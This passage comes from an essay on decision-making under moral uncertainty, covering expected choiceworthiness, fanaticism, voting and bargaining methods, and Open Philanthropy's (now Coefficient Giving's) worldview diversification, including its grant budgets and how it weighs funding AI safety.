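These results are about which outcomes are better. They favour something close to a utilitarian ranking of populations, but they do not show that a person may kill or lie to bring about the top-ranked outcome.

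### Doug's lie

A theory can also swamp utilitarianism. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He gives 99% credence to utilitarianism, on which the lie scores 9.99, and 1% to an absolutist view on which no benefit can justify lying. If lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist view, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, and MEC implies that Doug should let ten people die. In practice the result is worse, because Doug should also give some credence to a view on which abandoning the ten is infinitely wrong, and then MEC cannot guide his choice at all.

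MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. They also respond that absolutism may only rank options, without any measure of how much worse lying is, in which case maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) needs a different method for including it.

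Their third response is that Doug could compare the two theories differently. The infinite penalty arises if he assumes that they agree about the value of a life. He could assume instead that they agree about the badness of lying, in which case saving a life matters infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism. If he gives this version of utilitarianism at least one ninety-ninth as much credence as absolutism, MEC implies that he should lie. This saves the ten people, but only because utilitarianism now has infinite stakes too. The same version would outweigh the finite prohibition in the killing example, even if the killing saved only two people.

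Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the first response works. Suppose a person has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory on which two options score 10 and 5, and 0.001% in a theory on which they score 5 and 1,000,000. MEC gives the first option about 10 and the second about 15, so the second wins. A standard solution in decision theory is to convert scores into utilities that level off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the first option wins by about 10 to 5. But then a gain of 100,000 on one theory and a gain of 10,000 on another both count as about 100. A person who finds the second theory very slightly more likely must therefore follow it, despite the tenfold difference in stakes. A person who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a ceiling.

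Baker also points out that any theory can be scaled up into one that gives the same verdicts but with higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues treat each scaled-up version as a separate theory, so a version of Kantian or contractualist ethics could have the highest stakes and swamp the others as easily as utilitarianism could. Utilitarianism does have an advantage when the number of people affected is what makes the stakes high.

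### Voting and bargaining

Other methods limit how much influence a theory can have. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by credence in each theory. In their version of the trolley problem, Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch to divert the trolley, or push a large man in front of it.

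| Sophie's option | Utilitarianism (40%) | Simple Kantianism (30%) | Sophisticated Kantianism (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Flip the switch | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Push the man | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.9 |

Sophie should flip the switch, and the scores would be the same if flipping it saved five billion people. But if the large man goes home and she can no longer push him, doing nothing beats flipping the switch by 0.2 to −0.2. Removing the worst option reverses her choice between the other two. MacAskill and colleagues recognize that their method can do this and tentatively accept it.

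MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. The method rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and then averages them, weighted by credence in each theory. The aim is to give equally credible theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to calculate the variance over only the options at hand rather than all conceivable options, partly because nobody could survey them all.

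When there are only two options, the stakes make no difference in this version. Unless a theory is indifferent between the options, rescaling gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever their original scores. So someone who is 80% confident in the prohibition on killing should never kill one person to save others, whether five lives are at stake or five billion, and someone who is 51% confident in utilitarianism should kill one person to save two. Baker imagines someone torn equally between Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. It seems obvious that charity should get most of this person's money, but variance voting gives the two views equal weight.

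Taking the variance over all conceivable options would make the stakes matter again. Each theory would keep the same scale from one choice to the next, so five billion lives would weigh more than five. But a large enough number of lives could then outweigh any finite prohibition, as under MEC.

In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to one's credence in it, and they bargain and vote. Delegates can trade votes on issues that hardly matter to their theory for support on issues that matter more. Utilitarian delegates might, for instance, agree to the keeping of everyday promises in return for more spending on preventing pandemics. Formal bargaining theory replaces the imagined debate with a calculation. In Nash's version, one takes each theory's gain over what would happen without agreement, raises it to the power of one's credence in the theory, and picks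 the option with the largest product of these numbers. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million does not change the choice, so higher stakes alone cannot make a theory win. McLaughlin nevertheless cites Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that the Nash approach is "not completely immune from fanaticism".

McLaughlin replies that these methods avoid swamping only if they give up universal domain. He calls the moral parliament little more than a metaphor and says that even its worked-out versions cannot rank every pair of options. Anyone who says that two theories cannot be compared also accepts that some values are incomparable, as many pluralists believe. McLaughlin sees no good reason to accept incomparability between theories but forbid it within them. He is a little over 60% confident that we should give up universal domain altogether and use utilitarianism as a model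 that works in some contexts.

This argument is persuasive about the parliament but less so about variance voting. A reader objected that variance voting can rank any finite set of options as long as each theory can. McLaughlin answered that it cannot be extended to unlimited sets. But it can still compare any two options. It has a different serious defect, which is that its rankings can be inconsistent from one set of options to another. With three theories, for example, it may favour A over B, B over C and C over A when it compares them in pairs.

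### Makins's remedy

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (forthcoming in *Ergo*), Nicholas Makins proposes changing the numbers that go into the calculation. Under MEC, a person asks how much value each theory gives an option. Makins would have them ask how much they would want the option if the theory were true, given everything they care about, including their own interests. They would still weight each answer by their credence in the theory.

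Suppose the person with 80% credence in the prohibition on killing could kill one person to save others. When she imagines that utilitarianism is true, her desire to kill never rises above 500, however many she would save. When she imagines that the prohibition is true, the desire is −1,000. The average is at most 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −700, so she never kills. The stakes still influence her, but only within the limit set by her own desires.

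Makins's method also works for moral codes without numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, and it needs no common scale between theories, because all the desires belong to one person. But it avoids swamping by letting people care less about a theory's demands than the theory requires. Makins accepts this, because he is asking how people can best pursue what they want, and he allows that someone may act rationally and still deserve moral criticism. MacAskill and colleagues have in mind a conscientious person who wants above all to do what is right. If her desires match the full stakes of every theory, Makins's calculation gives the same answer as MEC, and she kills once N passes 4,001.

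## Worldview diversification in grantmaking

A foundation torn between several moral theories can divide its money among them, unlike someone in a trolley problem, who must either flip the switch or leave it alone. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has worked roughly this way for about a decade. It gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). The organisation puts significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview that it finds highly plausible.

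A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can be moral, factual or methodological, and are often hard to separate. A donor might prefer malaria nets to animal charities because she thinks a hen's suffering matters less than a person's, because she doubts that hens suffer much, or because she distrusts calculations built on guesses about either. Moral uncertainty covers only how much the suffering matters, so worldview diversification is only partly a response to it.

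### Hens and malaria nets

Karnofsky begins with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns pressing companies to go cage-free spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life, or one cent per year.

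Someone who counts hens equally with humans should therefore conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a human counts 100 times as much as a hen, the campaigns are still 100 times better. If hens do not matter at all, the campaigns do no good. Karnofsky thinks the right exchange rate is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two are about equally good. With perfect information, one worldview would probably turn out far better than the others. Swamping then applies to budgets, because a funder who thinks a worldview might be 10,000 times better should back it even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

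Karnofsky does not think foundations have the reason to diversify that investors do, which is to avoid ruin. A foundation that achieves nothing suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy, so Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, caring only about the expected amount of good.

### Two arguments for spreading the money

Karnofsky's expected-value argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving that sum to each of the ten yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving ten times the sum to the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10.

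The answer changes if the best worldview is much better than the rest. If it is k times as good, spreading yields k + 9 and concentrating yields 2k, so concentrating wins once k is above 9. In the hen example, k is 10,000, so concentrating yields 20,000 and spreading yields 10,009. Karnofsky concedes that the argument for spreading fails when worldviews differ by orders of magnitude. He tends to think of the plausible ones as "in the same ballpark" once he allows for doubts about the expected-value method, but he finds this hard to model formally, and it is also hard to reconcile with his calculation about hens.

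Uncertainty adds less to the argument than it seems to. In another version, the funder has misjudged two of the ten worldviews without knowing which, and one is actually worth 1,000 units and the other nothing. Spreading then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent best yields 208 on average. But if ten times the money did ten times the good, concentrating would average 1,040, slightly more than spreading. The whole advantage of spreading comes from diminishing returns, because a risk-neutral funder gains nothing from hedging itself. A committed utilitarian could accept every step, so the argument does not answer the charge of utilitarianism.

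Karnofsky's other argument treats the worldviews as people whose values no amount of reflection would reconcile. He imagines them making an agreement behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows who will get the money. They might agree that whoever gets vastly more than the rest will put some of it into the causes that matter most to each of the others. If ten parties are equally likely to get all the money, and spending all of it on one cause achieves 2 units of good while spending a tenth achieves 1, each party expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units without an agreement and 1 unit with an agreement to split the money equally. Each party judges the agreement by its own values, so they don't have to agree on how to weigh the welfare of hens against that of humans.

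This argument is a better answer to the charge, because a utilitarian who already holds the money has no obvious reason to honour an agreement that nobody ever made. A funder who honours it anyway is treating other outlooks fairly at some sacrifice to its own. However, the agreement covers only how to share out money, not whether a funder may lie or steal to get more of it, which critics wanted to know after FTX. Karnofsky also thinks the policy makes sense only for large funders, not for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, so most effective altruists cannot cite it in their own defence.

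### Separate budgets and fairness agreements

Karnofsky turned the policy into a plan for budgets in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018). He distinguished three main worldviews. The long-termist worldview judges grants by how much they improve civilization's long-run prospects. The other two consider a shorter period, and one counts animals while the other counts only humans. Each would have its own budget and its own standard for approving grants.

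The alternative was to measure every grant in one unit, which would probably have sent nearly all the money to a single worldview. The choice of unit could decide which one, as it did for Harry's chicken dinner. If the unit is a human life, a 10% chance that a hen's life is worth 1% of that is enough to direct a great deal of money to hens. If the unit is a hen's life, a 10% chance that a human life is worth an astronomical number of hens' lives strongly favours spending on humans. Karnofsky adds that some people favour conventional giving because they distrust such calculations, so using one to decide whether they are right begs the question.

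Karnofsky also thought that a funder should sometimes take an exceptional opportunity even if another option scores higher in the common unit. In his example, cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of 5 years of human good per dollar and ordinary health charities do 0.002. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would do 2. This is 1,000 times better than the other ways of helping people but less than half as good as the campaigns, and Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it.

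Open Philanthropy planned to set each worldview's budget partly by how plausible it found the worldview and partly by how much was at stake if it were true. It would also consider what deals supporters of different worldviews might make with one another. For example, long-termists might get extra money if the risk of civilization permanently collapsing within a century turned out to be above some level, and near-termists might get extra if the risk was low. Open Philanthropy could then enforce this "fairness agreement", which both sides would have accepted before anyone had studied the risks.

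Karnofsky expected at least 50% of the money to go to long-termist work. He was sceptical of the population ethics that best supports long-termism, but he thought it had the most value at stake, and cited Greaves and Ord's paper on population axiology. Larger stakes therefore still justified more money, but separate budgets kept long-termist work from receiving all of it. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning well-evidenced help for the less fortunate, because Karnofsky wanted to be ethical by many standards, some of them not consequentialist, and would feel he had failed if he gave nothing to people in plain need. This part of the plan is the closest to MacAskill's reply.

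### Objections on the EA Forum

Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder who gives each cause a fixed sum every year can miss changes that would be improvements by the standards of every worldview. Suppose an extra $1 million would save 300 lives or spare 1 million hens this year, and 200 lives or 3 million hens next year. Moving $1 million from the animal budget to the health budget this year, and $1 million the other way next year, would save 100 more lives and spare 2 million more hens than keeping the budgets fixed.

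The worldviews could trade, as delegates do in a moral parliament, but Sempere dislikes exchange rates that depend on how stubbornly each side bargains. He would rather estimate what results in each area are worth and equalize returns across areas. He admits these estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

The 2018 plan offers part of an answer, because it lets each budget save money for a better year. In the example, the animal budget could save its $1 million and later spare 3 million hens instead of 1 million. The health budget would still miss its gain unless it could borrow. Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to accept some inefficiency, since stable budgets helped its specialists plan and spared them from comparing every grant with every other cause.

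Later in 2023, another critic on the Forum objected that animals were getting only about 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-termist funding, and wanted that share to rise towards a majority. The critic used estimates from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, of how much different animals' welfare matters, and argued that on these figures the best campaigns for hens do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities.

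Emily Oehlsen, who led the grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy put the gap at no more than tenfold, which was within the margin of error. It used lower moral weights for animals than Rethink Priorities and a narrower range for how good or bad their lives can be. It had already funded many of the strongest campaigns since 2016, so it expected the next grant to do about a fifth as much good as the average in the analysis behind the critic's figure. Each area had its own bar for funding, and Oehlsen said the organisation was unsure whether to try to equalise returns across areas.

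The reply weakens the claim of a thousandfold gap, but it does not fully justify the split. As another commenter objected, wide uncertainty is no reason to give less to the area that looks more cost-effective. Karnofsky's ten-worldview example also favours concentrating funding once the gap is slightly below tenfold. If the gap is near tenfold, the separate bars depend on the argument that human and animal welfare cannot be measured on one scale.

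### Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which replaced the 2016 essay as its public explanation of the policy, now presents incommensurability as the most compelling argument and puts expected value second. It lists four worldviews, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving says it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a shared metric or precise formula. It accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard and acknowledges that its view of incommensurability is controversial.

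In theory, worldview diversification is further from utilitarianism than MEC is. MEC needs a common scale, and Coefficient Giving doubts that one exists. The organisation has in effect accepted incomparability, as McLaughlin recommended.

Coefficient Giving still tries to maximize the good it does within each worldview. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that if the organization's bar for health grants differed from GiveWell's, it could do more good "for free" by moving money towards the higher bar. Sempere makes the same case for equalizing returns, but Coefficient Giving applies it here only within global health and wellbeing.

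Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Of this, $351 million went to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (up from $168 million in 2024) and $65 million to biosecurity, together around 40% of the total. The organisation's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million, but does not give separate figures.

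Both sides have grown quickly since. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) expects AI safety commitments to pass $1 billion this year, about as much as the commitment to GiveWell, a one-off surge. It is hard to tell how closely the overall split follows the four worldviews. In a Forum thread started by Dalva, a commenter noted that the organisation used to publish all its grants but now features only selected ones.

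### Whether concern about AI needs utilitarian premises

A footnote in Karnofsky's 2016 essay ties one case for reducing global catastrophic risks to total utilitarianism. Someone who accepts that theory may also accept the "astronomical waste" argument, on which extinction would be a catastrophe chiefly because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. Given some further premises, work on these risks has a far higher expected value than anything else. But utilitarianism alone does not commit anyone to working on AI risk. The same footnote describes a total utilitarian who thinks our effects on the far future are too hard to predict and therefore prefers measurable help for people today.

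A person does not have to be a utilitarian to worry about catastrophic risk. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that AI might kill people alive now and everyone they know, and that this is reason enough to care without any theory about distant generations. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2018, writing that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth its cost for the current generation alone.

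Coefficient Giving's own bar for health grants gives a rough idea of how large the reduction would have to be. The bar is $100 for a year of healthy life, so $1 billion should buy 10 million years. If AI killed all 8 billion people now alive, and they had 40 years left on average, the loss would be 320 billion years. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would therefore match the health grants if it lowered the chance of that outcome by

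10 million / 320 billion = 1 in 32,000

If the chance starts at 5%, the money has to reduce it by about one part in 1,600. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Whether AI safety grants achieve that much is a very uncertain empirical question. The calculation does add up small benefits to billions of people, so someone who thinks that no number of tiny chances can outweigh a child's life may still prefer malaria nets.

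Population ethics matters much more if the grants achieve far less than this. Karnofsky thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would come to see preventing extinction as worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. On that view, a billion dollars would be well spent even if it lowered the risk by one part in many billions. Someone who cares only about the present generation would stop funding AI safety long before its effect on the risk became that small.

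A funder with a diversified policy would pay for AI safety from different budgets depending on the case for it. If the case depends on future generations, the money should come from the long-termist budget and should shrink if the funder loses confidence in that worldview. If the risk to living people is enough to justify the work, AI safety can also compete with malaria nets for near-termist money, provided that it meets the same standard. The two worldviews might also favor different grants. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be about half as bad as extinction for the present generation, but a long-termist could regard extinction as incomparably worse and spend almost everything on preventing it.

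Coefficient Giving's recent statements draw on both cases. Its Global Catastrophic Risk worldview covers events that could cause extraordinary harm as well as ones that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Interviewed in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that the early interest in AI had rested on a low probability of a very big outcome. He then said that the animal work was "also based on a utilitarian-ish view", which suggests that he saw the early AI work similarly. Coefficient Giving gives factual reasons for spending more on AI in 2026. It thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and that organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. Shorter timelines strengthen the near-termist case in particular, because more of the people at risk are already alive.
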